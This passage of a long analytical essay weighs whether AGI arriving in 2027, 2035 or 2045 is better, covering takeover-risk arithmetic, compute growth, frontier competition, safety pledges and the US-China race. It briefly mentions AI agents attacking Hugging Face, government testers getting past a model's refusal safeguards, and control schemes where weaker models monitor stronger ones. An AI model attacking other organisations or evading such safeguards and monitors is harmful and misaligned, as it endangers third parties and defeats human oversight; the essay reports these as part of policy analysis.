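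The last two factors are the most speculative. Mia thinks people would be likely to lock in hastily chosen values if timelines are very short, and she worries more about AI-driven persuasion corrupting what people value if timelines are long. Will expects an open society to be better at letting good ideas win. But he also takes seriously Mia's suggestion that persuasion after AGI could be so dangerous that only state control of information would protect people, which would count in favour of a Chinese lead. He says he is particularly unsure about this factor.

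### Adding the risk of takeover

All of these numbers are conditional on humans avoiding AI takeover, so we can't yet tell from them which date is safer. Forethought expects takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, partly because safety research will have had more money and more years of scientific progress to build on. A slower takeoff also helps because the most practical defences use weaker, trusted models to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones, and a sudden jump in capability could leave the weaker models too far behind. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of the difference in takeover risk.

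Which year is better overall depends on the missing number, the relative chance of avoiding takeover. On Mia's recomputed figures, 2027 is worth 1.34 times as much as 2045 if there is no takeover, so 2045 is better overall only if avoiding takeover is more than 1.34 times as likely as in 2027. For Will, the ratio is 1.04.

| Chance of avoiding takeover in 2027 | Chance needed in 2045, Mia | Chance needed in 2045, Will |
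|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 52% |
| 60% | 80.4% | 62% |
| 70% | 94% | 73% |
| 80% | Impossible | 83% |
| 90% | Impossible | 93% |

On Mia's numbers, an improvement from 60% to 80% is therefore slightly too small to make the late future as good as the early one, while on Will's it is far more than enough. If the risk of takeover in 2027 is below about 25%, even eliminating it by 2045 wouldn't be enough on Mia's numbers. People who think takeover is unlikely should then prefer the earlier of the two dates, while people who think it likely have a much stronger reason to wait.

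Both estimators think the future is better if AGI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and Forethought also expects a lower risk of takeover, so both considerations favour 2035. If the chances of avoiding takeover are 60%, 70% and 80% for 2027, 2035 and 2045, Mia's totals become 0.126, 0.192 and 0.125, and Will's become 0.026, 0.048 and 0.034. On these figures, waiting eight years looks clearly worthwhile, but waiting another ten does not.

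Most of Mia's preference for 2027 over 2045 comes from the factors about values rather than from safety in the usual sense. Any future that isn't close to the best possible counts for nothing in the scoring, so a free and prosperous world that never became much better than that would score the same as extinction. Many people who ask whether short timelines are safer would be delighted with such a world.

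Counting only disasters excludes the last two factors. Mia's estimates then give a 74% chance of avoiding both extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes in 2027, and 71% in 2045. Will's give 79% and 76%. The early date is only about 3% better by either set of estimates. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in 2027, it needs to be only 62% in 2045 for the later date to be safer overall. Anyone who shares Forethought's view that takeover risk falls with time would probably accept an increase of that size.

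### How easily the order changes

Mia and Will at first expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They became much less sure after working through how much more likely a Chinese advantage becomes with longer timelines, and thought they could easily have put 2027 first on another day.

Small changes would reverse the order of 2027 and 2045. If Will raised his last factor for 2045 from 40.1% to 41.6%, the figure he uses for 2035, 2045 would come out slightly ahead. Mia would have to raise hers from 40% to 54%, a bigger change but a conceivable one for a number she calls a guess.

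Moving 2027 ahead of 2035 would take larger changes. Mia could do it by raising each of her last two factors for 2027 by about eight points. Will would have to raise his last factor for 2027 from 34.5% to 54%, or change several factors at once. The preference for the middle date is therefore somewhat more robust than the rest of the ranking, but the two estimators work together and share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimators.

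### Where safety work achieves most

Forethought made the estimate to help people decide which timelines to plan for. A future without takeover is worth more in the 2035 scenario, so cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in that scenario would do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet this condition, because on short timelines skilled people are scarce and fewer institutions are working on the problem. Funders probably don't meet it, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow twofold to sixfold. During a slower takeoff, donors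 might also be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research, and an AI workforce would be much easier to expand than a human one. But governments and other donors would have had longer to take up the best opportunities.

Work to improve a future without takeover, such as preventing coups, helps only if takeover is avoided. Forethought multiplies the improvement by the chance of avoiding takeover, so the same improvement is worth a third more if that chance is 80% than if it is 60%. It therefore tentatively recommends that people doing such work plan for dates like 2045. It is unsure whether they could achieve as much then, because people concerned about safety currently have close ties to the leading AI companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

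## What compute and competition have done since 2023

OpenAI and defenders of its 2023 case for an early start claimed that little computing power was unused, and that progress would be smoother if developers used new hardware as it became available. They also claimed that only a few developers were near the frontier, and that those few were unusually careful. Nobody can check Forethought's estimates for 2035 and 2045 yet, but more than three years of measurements are now available to test the 2023 claims.

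### How much room there was to scale

There was very little compute overhang in 2023, if that means chips that developers already have but aren't using. *Obsolete* reports that demand for AI chips exceeded supply, and that Elon Musk complained in May that the chips were harder to get than drugs.

The overhang was much larger if it includes chips that developers could soon buy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this money goes to AI, let alone to frontier training. If AGI had arrived in 2023, its developers could have multiplied their hardware as fast as factories could produce it, much as the forum critic of OpenAI's claim had argued. OpenAI's first premise therefore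 held only in the narrow sense, which excludes chips that developers had yet to buy.

Training runs have grown too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 1,600 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, or 4.2-fold growth a year. The computing power OpenAI used for training grew only about 2.8-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used about an eighth as much computing power, yet Epoch AI rated it the more capable model. The computing power estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both speculative.

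The computing power used in the largest training runs can't keep growing 4.2-fold a year for very long. Spending on hardware rises 77% a year and the hardware improves 1.4-fold, so the amount of computing power bought each year grows about 2.5-fold. The largest training runs therefore take a rising share of new computing power. If they took a tenth of it today (an invented figure), they would take all of it in a little over four years.

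Money doesn't seem to be the tightest limit yet. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Electricity may be harder to find. In 2024 Scott Alexander assumed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that each generation of GPT needs about 30 times the compute of the last, and concluded that a later one might need a gas pipeline the size of Nord Stream or a fusion reactor. New data centres also face local opposition. A column in Mint reports that many American politicians want to pause approvals, and predicts that this will force investors to ration the computing power that goes into new models.

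METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in late 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It saw no sign that a shortage of compute or data would hold back progress there over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

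Scaling can therefore probably continue for at least another year, and perhaps several. This weakens the case for haste, because spending could still jump if takeoff began now.

### Seven trillion dollars for chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete objected that this undercut his own argument about overhangs, and said it would be good to hear from him if he had changed his mind. It predicted that he wouldn't get the money, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

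Altman answered his critics in general terms but did not address the point about overhangs. He wrote that they could work to "help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail, as Daniel (2024) reports in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*.

One forum commenter gave a better defence, arguing that the plan made a slow takeoff *more* likely. If the world already spends trillions of dollars a year on chips before AI becomes transformative, investment has less room to rise sharply when it does. The reasoning about investment is sound, but new factories also increase the number of chips that can be made during takeoff. If factories are the main limit then, building more of them early makes a fast takeoff easier. Which effect is larger depends on whether money or manufacturing would run short first, and neither side settled that.

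The $7 trillion in Altman's plan looks less absurd than it did. If the capital spending of the four big companies kept growing by 77% a year, their total from 2025 onwards would pass that sum in 2029. However, they spend it mainly on data centres and the equipment inside them, while Altman's plan was for making chips.

OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, which Friar describes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* as the company's first custom chip for inference. An inference chip adds little to an overhang directly, but it can free other chips for training.

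### Whether progress has been smooth

If early spending prevents sudden jumps, there should have been few of them since 2023. The best single record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis of models released since 2023, it dated the acceleration to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score had since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

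To check that the change was real, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, where two separate straight lines predicted the left-out data best.

Since the break, progress on the index has closely followed a straight line. All 13 reasoning models that set a new record up to June 2026 scored within 2.2 points of that line, which is about eight weeks of progress. During the break itself, between June and December 2024, the record rose from 130.0 to 142.7, a gain that would have taken two years at the old rate.

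That jump came from a new way of training, and unused hardware doesn't seem to have caused it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the following year's gains also came largely without bigger training runs. The best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% between January and October 2025. This slightly resembles what Shulman and Sandberg feared, because the chips already existed when somebody found the new training method. Heavy spending on chips can't prevent a jump of this kind, and may make it larger.

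The regularity since then may also partly reflect how the index is built. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 doesn't really add the same amount of intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The statistical model behind the index determines the size of each step, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that AI's real-world abilities grow steadily.

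The index also mostly covers publicly available models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 but withheld it from general release. Epoch AI's table lists an early version without a score, so the smooth trend line omits the model that looked most like a jump. According to one forum analysis, Mythos represented more than eight months of progress in two months.

METR, which could see Anthropic's unreleased models, got less reassuring results. It estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

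There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. Infobae reports that METR warned that Anthropic's version of the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment more than they should need to.

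If METR is even roughly right, hardware also matters because AI systems that help with research run on chips, and developers have far more chips than they did in 2023. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth by usage used at least $23,000 worth, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A large stock of hardware on which to run AI researchers is the danger described in the overhang argument, and the early spending helped create it.

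Progress in released models has therefore been smooth since late 2024, as the premise assumes, but it was not smooth during the switch to reasoning models. It is unclear whether progress in the companies' internal systems has been smooth. The evidence also doesn't show that the spending caused the smooth stretch.

### How many developers are near the front

GPT-4 held the top score on the index for 352 days, and no model since has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which held the top score for a median of about seven weeks. Some of them beat the previous leader by a difference within the margin of error.

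In the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it, and OpenAI was in front for 668 of the 831 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, which makes the contest sound more even than it was, because often one OpenAI model replaced another.

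Later sources suggest the turnover has continued. According to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, the lead has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. On a different index, Anthropic overtook Google in November 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Whether there are more frontier developers now than in 2023 depends on how close to the lead a developer has to be. Going by the best released model of each developer in Epoch AI's September data, the numbers are:

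| Distance from the best score | End of 2023 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | 1 | 2 |
| Up to 7.5 points | 2 | 8 |
| Up to 10 points | 6 | 8 |

The eight in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. (Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate.)

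The leaders also improve faster now, so measuring the gap in time is fairer than measuring it in points. A gap of 7.5 points was more than a year of progress in 2023 but only about six months in 2026. At the end of 2023, only OpenAI had a model as good as the best one from nine months earlier, GPT-4. In mid-August 2026, nine developers met the same nine-month standard: the eight already named and the Chinese company Z.ai.

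Catching up also seems to take less computing power than it did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores about the same as GPT-5 did eight months earlier, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that it took about a seventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5.

V4-Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. DeepSeek itself said that V4 was three to six months behind.

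A lag of four to seven months gives a careful leader little time. Once an open-weight model has caught up, a leader that has stopped for safety can no longer keep that level of capability from careless users, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

In 2023 only a few developers were at the frontier, as the forum writers assumed. They forecast that more would join, and more have, though only two or three companies are still competing for first place. The writers argued for speed because AGI might then arrive before the field filled up, and much of that chance has already gone. But the newcomers joined during years of rapid development, when revenues were growing several-fold a year, so their arrival is at least as good evidence that racing attracts competitors as that delay does.

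### Whether the leaders stayed careful

The plan to keep careful companies in front depends on their willingness to slow down when it matters. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

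Such a lead is rare. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic had the top-scoring released model for only 124 days, in two separate periods. Judging by the public scores, the old promise would apply only occasionally, and only when the companies were furthest apart.

Anthropic may have been right to do this. As Gan's model suggests, a lab that stops alone achieves fairly little, and it probably also loses the race. But if so, the concentration argument is much weaker, because it depends on a cautious leader being able to slow down.

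A few weeks later, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of what it could do in a cyberattack, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which seemed nearly as capable of carrying one out. The release showed how little one company can achieve by holding back a model. OpenAI relied on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The British government's AI Security Institute found a way around all of them with six hours of expert work. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe, though it might well have been.

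In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It later described this as "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. It now expects AGI to develop continuously and prefers to learn from systems in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that this suits the company commercially. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the gradual approach and was sensible given what people knew then.

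Some changes have gone the other way. The staff time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew fastest after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. This figure doesn't show whether safety's share of the company's research has risen. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. By December OpenAI had agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, as Zvi notes in *AI #197*. Some developers also paused parts of their work during the year.

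But METR was at Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal, and found the company improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

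The leaders still worry about the danger, and say so in public more than most industries would. But the premise that they would hold back while a rival was close behind has mostly proved wrong. It is unclear whether they will hold back more under an agreement that binds them all.

### Why one history cannot settle the question

All of these premises are comparisons. OpenAI said that an early start would lead to less overhang and easier coordination than a late one, but we can observe only what actually happened up to 2026, not the alternative.

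The measurements since 2023 are compatible with several accounts of what would have happened if investors had put half as much money into AI over that period. Reasoning models might have appeared at about the same time but on fewer chips, which would have made the jump of late 2024 smaller. Or the idea might have come two years later, when chips were about twice as good for the money, and the jump would have been bigger. Lower expected profits might have led Meta and xAI to give up on the frontier, or the slower pace might have let a dozen others reach it. Anthropic might have kept its pledge because nobody was close behind it, or it might never have raised enough money to matter.

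Spending, competition, training methods and safety policies all changed within the same three years and affected one another, so their separate effects are hard to identify. Showing that the spending made progress smoother, for example, would require separating its effect from that of reasoning models, which arrived partway through. The record also stops before the most important period. Steady progress towards AGI could still be followed by a sudden takeoff, particularly if AI is only now starting to speed up its own development.

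Comparing developers gives a little more evidence. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart, and the one trained with far more compute didn't perform better. If one developer stopped for several months while its rivals carried on, its return would show how quickly it could catch up using the hardware it had saved. But it could also copy what its rivals had learned in the meantime, which would not be possible if everyone had stopped.

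## How the answer depends on the United States and China

A developer that stops alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, and many people fear the same would happen to a country that slows down alone. In arguments about timelines, the rival country is nearly always China. People who expect China to grow stronger relative to the United States see a reason to want AGI early, while people who think the two countries could reach an agreement see a reason to wait.

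The date AGI arrives matters in four ways. American companies lead today but might not in 2045. The United States and its allies control the supply of the most advanced chips, and China is trying to learn to make its own. Different people will hold office later. And the longer AGI takes, the more likely a war comes first. The evidence consists of measurements, forecasts and a short political record, and most of it concerns the next year or two.

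### Why the length of the wait matters

In 2023, *Are short timelines actually bad?* gave avoiding a race with China as a reason to prefer short timelines. It argued that China might be a bigger player if the boom in language models came ten years later, and that international coordination looked much harder than domestic coordination. It also argued that the United States might have to "shake hands with China eventually", but that it would be better to have years of experience with powerful systems by then.

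A commenter agreed that short timelines gave China less chance of having the leading companies and so reduced the pressure to rush, but gave the argument much weight only if a long timeline meant 30 years rather than ten.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose early AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if the United States leads, and either a long or a short wait lowers that to 25%. The long wait raises China's chance of leading from 10% to 50%, and the short one raises it only to 20%. The long wait makes the world less safe if a Chinese lead adds more than 12.5 percentage points to the risk. The short wait does so only if a Chinese lead adds more than 50 points, and few people would believe it adds that much.

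Another participant thought American companies were several years ahead of China but much closer to each other, and so worried more about the race between those companies. That estimate of the lead over China now looks far too high. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. A lead of months could disappear within ten years, so the argument about China is stronger over that period than the participant allowed.

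### How far behind China is

In late 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It estimated that Chinese AI was about nine months behind American AI. That is about two months more than Epoch AI's estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

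ChinaTalk then estimates how far behind China would be if its companies could not follow American work so closely. It calls following closely "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding just behind someone else. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies also adopt efficiency gains that American ones have already proved, and buy training data months later for much less money. They learn partly from published research and partly from theft.

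The main input is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole reduces it slightly more, and concludes that China is 6 to 7 months behind as measured by released models and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

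Chinese companies could instead be making up the missing months by using their chips more cleverly. ChinaTalk doubts this, because labs with more computing power can run more experiments, and Chinese inventions help American labs too. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, as ChinaTalk admits, and an error of several months would not be surprising.

Other estimates vary more widely:

| Source | How far China is behind |
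|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average for released models since 2023 | 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk, allowing for unreleased models | About 9 months |
| Donald Trump, September 2026 | 12 to 18 months |
| Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, with smuggled chips and stolen technology | 1 to 2 years |
| The same, without them | 4 to 5 years |

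The figure from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and produces podcasts on AI risk, probably rests on much the same data as ChinaTalk's, so it is not independent confirmation. Astral Codex Ten was describing what China's planners hope to achieve. Its numbers are much larger than ChinaTalk's, but both sets imply that China would be much further behind without American technology.

Chinese commentators prefer to measure the gap by performance. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. This is compatible with a gap of seven months, because if the best test scores rise by 5% a year, a developer six months behind will score about 2.5% lower.

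A single test can overstate a model's abilities even more. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws in software, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that nobody had independently verified the result and that Mythos was well ahead on other tests.

### If the United States slowed down alone

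In his September essay calling on the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. Taken literally, this means a seven-month lead allows a total delay of seven months. ChinaTalk argues that a longer delay is possible, because Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. It concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

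One of two policies ChinaTalk examines is a government limit on what companies put into frontier development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by much less than half.

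The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough check. Sixteen is four doublings, so if 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.3 months. The American lead would then be:

| Computing power American labs keep | Without drafting | If drafting still gains China 6.5 months | If drafting recovers half the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
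| Half | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

The last column is probably the more realistic of the two that include drafting, because a follower learns less from a leader who is only slightly ahead. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore looks reasonable for a limit that halves computing power, but a limit of a quarter leaves little room for error.

A ceiling on computing power is riskier than a fixed share. If American labs could not increase their computing power at all while China's doubled every year, their 16-fold advantage would be gone in four years.

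The other policy is to let companies keep building but make them hold each new model back for longer while they test it. This is not really pacing, because capability inside the companies grows as fast as before. ChinaTalk supposes that drafting is worth six months to China and that American labs hold their models for six months longer. Chinese labs then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. With ChinaTalk's estimate that American labs already hold their best models for about two months, the possible results are:

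| | China's gap to released American models | China's gap to the best unreleased ones |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7 months | 9 months |
| Six-month delay, China loses no progress | 1 month | 9 months |
| Six-month delay, China loses three months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Six-month delay, China loses six months | 7 months | 15 months |

The delay therefore never shrinks the true gap in this example, and may widen it. But in the second row, China would *appear* to have almost caught up, and American politicians might react by cancelling the delay.

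#### Objections to slowing down alone

All of these figures rest on the assumption that computing power will produce about as much progress in future as it did in the past. But if one country lets AI systems take over much of the research and its rival forbids this, the rival could fall behind much faster than the table for computing power implies. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate for a slowdown just before AGI, when a slowdown would matter most.

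Chinese companies can also learn from unreleased models. Spies can steal a model's trained parameters, and a longer delay makes theft more valuable and gives the thieves more time.

Chinese developers may soon gain less from distilling US models. Anthropic reports early evidence that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences hold, China will fall further behind even without a slowdown, but delaying releases would then set it back less.

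ChinaTalk doubts that defenses against Chinese companies copying American models will hold completely. Resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop others from copying its programming skills, because the code it writes and the tools it uses remain visible. Chinese companies seem to have copied programming skills more than any others, and these skills also matter most for automating AI research.

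Even if the estimates were exact, they wouldn't show how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it would need to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and she suspects the real one is "the larger, the better". One way to get a larger lead is to develop American AI faster, so the United States could keep accelerating indefinitely without ever deciding that its lead is large enough to slow down.

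### Who controls the chips

The American lead depends largely on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the world's best chips and relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022 the United States has stopped TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives this as the main reason China never fully catches up in the group's scenario and stays three to six months behind through 2028.

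Chinese companies have got around the controls on a large scale. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from chips its companies use remotely in other countries, and another fifth from smuggled chips. The United States acted against both in November 2026. A new rule restricts the computing power that foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies, and Nvidia began tracking the location of its chips.

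If both sources vanished, China would lose about 45% of its computing power, and the American advantage would grow from 16 times to about 29 times. At 3.3 months per doubling, that would add nearly three months to China's lag. The real effect will probably be smaller at first, because China's largest companies have stockpiles and middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places like Japan or Kazakhstan.

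Smaller companies are more exposed to the new restrictions, which could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, planned for November, until early 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all foreign computing power, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and American officials will decide case by case.

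#### How soon China could make its own

China's planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, according to Astral Codex Ten. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind". Analysts whom Lin cites expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the gap by 2027, but they expect Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term.

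In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who also worked on technology at the National Security Council, rejects Jensen Huang's claim that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in making chips. Huang's company, Nvidia, wants to sell chips in China, which gives him a reason to argue that export controls don't work.

If ten years is about right, the American advantage in chips should last until the mid-2030s, so someone who wants the United States to lead has a reason to prefer AGI in 2032 to AGI in 2045. That reason doesn't apply to preferring 2028 to 2032, because China would lack the chips in both years.

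The US export controls may speed up China's move to an independent chip supply. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, argues that letting Chinese companies use advanced chips abroad was a deliberate trade-off, because it drew their business away from China's own chip factories. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully independent supply chain. However, China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States is willing to sell. This suggests that Beijing would pursue independence even if the controls were looser.

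Export controls are most useful if AGI comes soon, because China can't build a leading chip industry in two years. Over twenty years, they might help China by forcing it to build one. By contrast, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* points out that new American chip factories would come too late to affect the outcome if takeoff comes soon.

### Taiwan and the risk of war

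The world's most important chip factories, run by TSMC, are in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States helps to arm. A war over Taiwan could kill a great many people even if it never became nuclear. It would probably also destroy or close the factories, which would delay AGI for everyone.

A war over Taiwan would probably hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, since American companies get nearly all their best chips from TSMC and China is learning to do without them. For now, China also depends on TSMC through the Nvidia chips its companies rent and smuggle, which gives it one more reason for restraint. That reason weakens as China makes more of its own chips. If Beijing believed that the United States was about to build superintelligence with Taiwanese chips, it might also see a blockade as its last chance to prevent this.

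War is a state risk, because the danger accumulates every year. But the arrival of AGI might also cause a war, particularly if it came suddenly. Suppose the risk of war in an ordinary year is 1%, and the arrival of AGI adds a 10% risk if it comes in two years but only 4% if it comes in twenty, because the governments have had time to prepare. The total risk of war is then about 12% with early AGI and 21% with late AGI. If the ordinary risk is instead 0.3% a year, the totals are 10.5% and 9.6%, so late AGI is slightly safer.

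In this example, the answer changes at an ordinary risk of about 0.36% a year. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war between the United States and China that precisely. The calculation also assumes that a successful AGI ends the danger of war. That might be true if one country became dominant, but probably not if both had AGI.

### Deterring each other by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that neither country may be able to race all the way to superintelligence, because each would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and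 says it already describes the situation fairly well. If they are right, a country gains little by hurrying, because its rival would stop it before it succeeded.

Whether the threat is credible depends on how much the attacker expects to lose by attacking and how likely the attack is to work. In an invented example, China counts American dominance as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 300, and thinks an attack on a data centre has a 20% chance of starting a war. Attacking then carries an expected loss of 60. If an attack is certain to stop the project, China attacks once it thinks the project has more than a 60% chance of success. If an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping the project, it can reduce China's expected loss from American dominance by at most 50, so China never attacks and the deterrent fails.

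Training a frontier model today takes a huge data centre that a satellite can easily find. In fifteen years a developer might need far fewer chips and could spread them over many sites or put them underground, which would make sabotage harder. But a longer wait also gives the American and Chinese governments time to agree on which projects they would regard as threatening. Without such an agreement, one government might bomb a harmless project or recognise a dangerous one too late, which is much more likely if takeoff is fast.

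A large lead also weakens the deterrent. Noahpinion argues that hacking with AI does not create mutually assured destruction the way nuclear weapons do, because the country with the better AI can attack its rival's systems while using the same AI to defend its own. The weaker country might have only physical attacks left, which are the most likely to start a war.

Wang now runs AI at Meta. In November 2026 he published an essay warning that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Sabotage by states would reduce that danger only if it stopped the projects.

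### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wants AI capability to grow slowly enough for safety work and outside reviewers to keep up, though he does not propose stopping progress. He also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they can slow down without falling behind. To protect that lead, he asks the United States to tighten controls on chip exports and crack down on distillation. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other hostile countries did not slow down as well.

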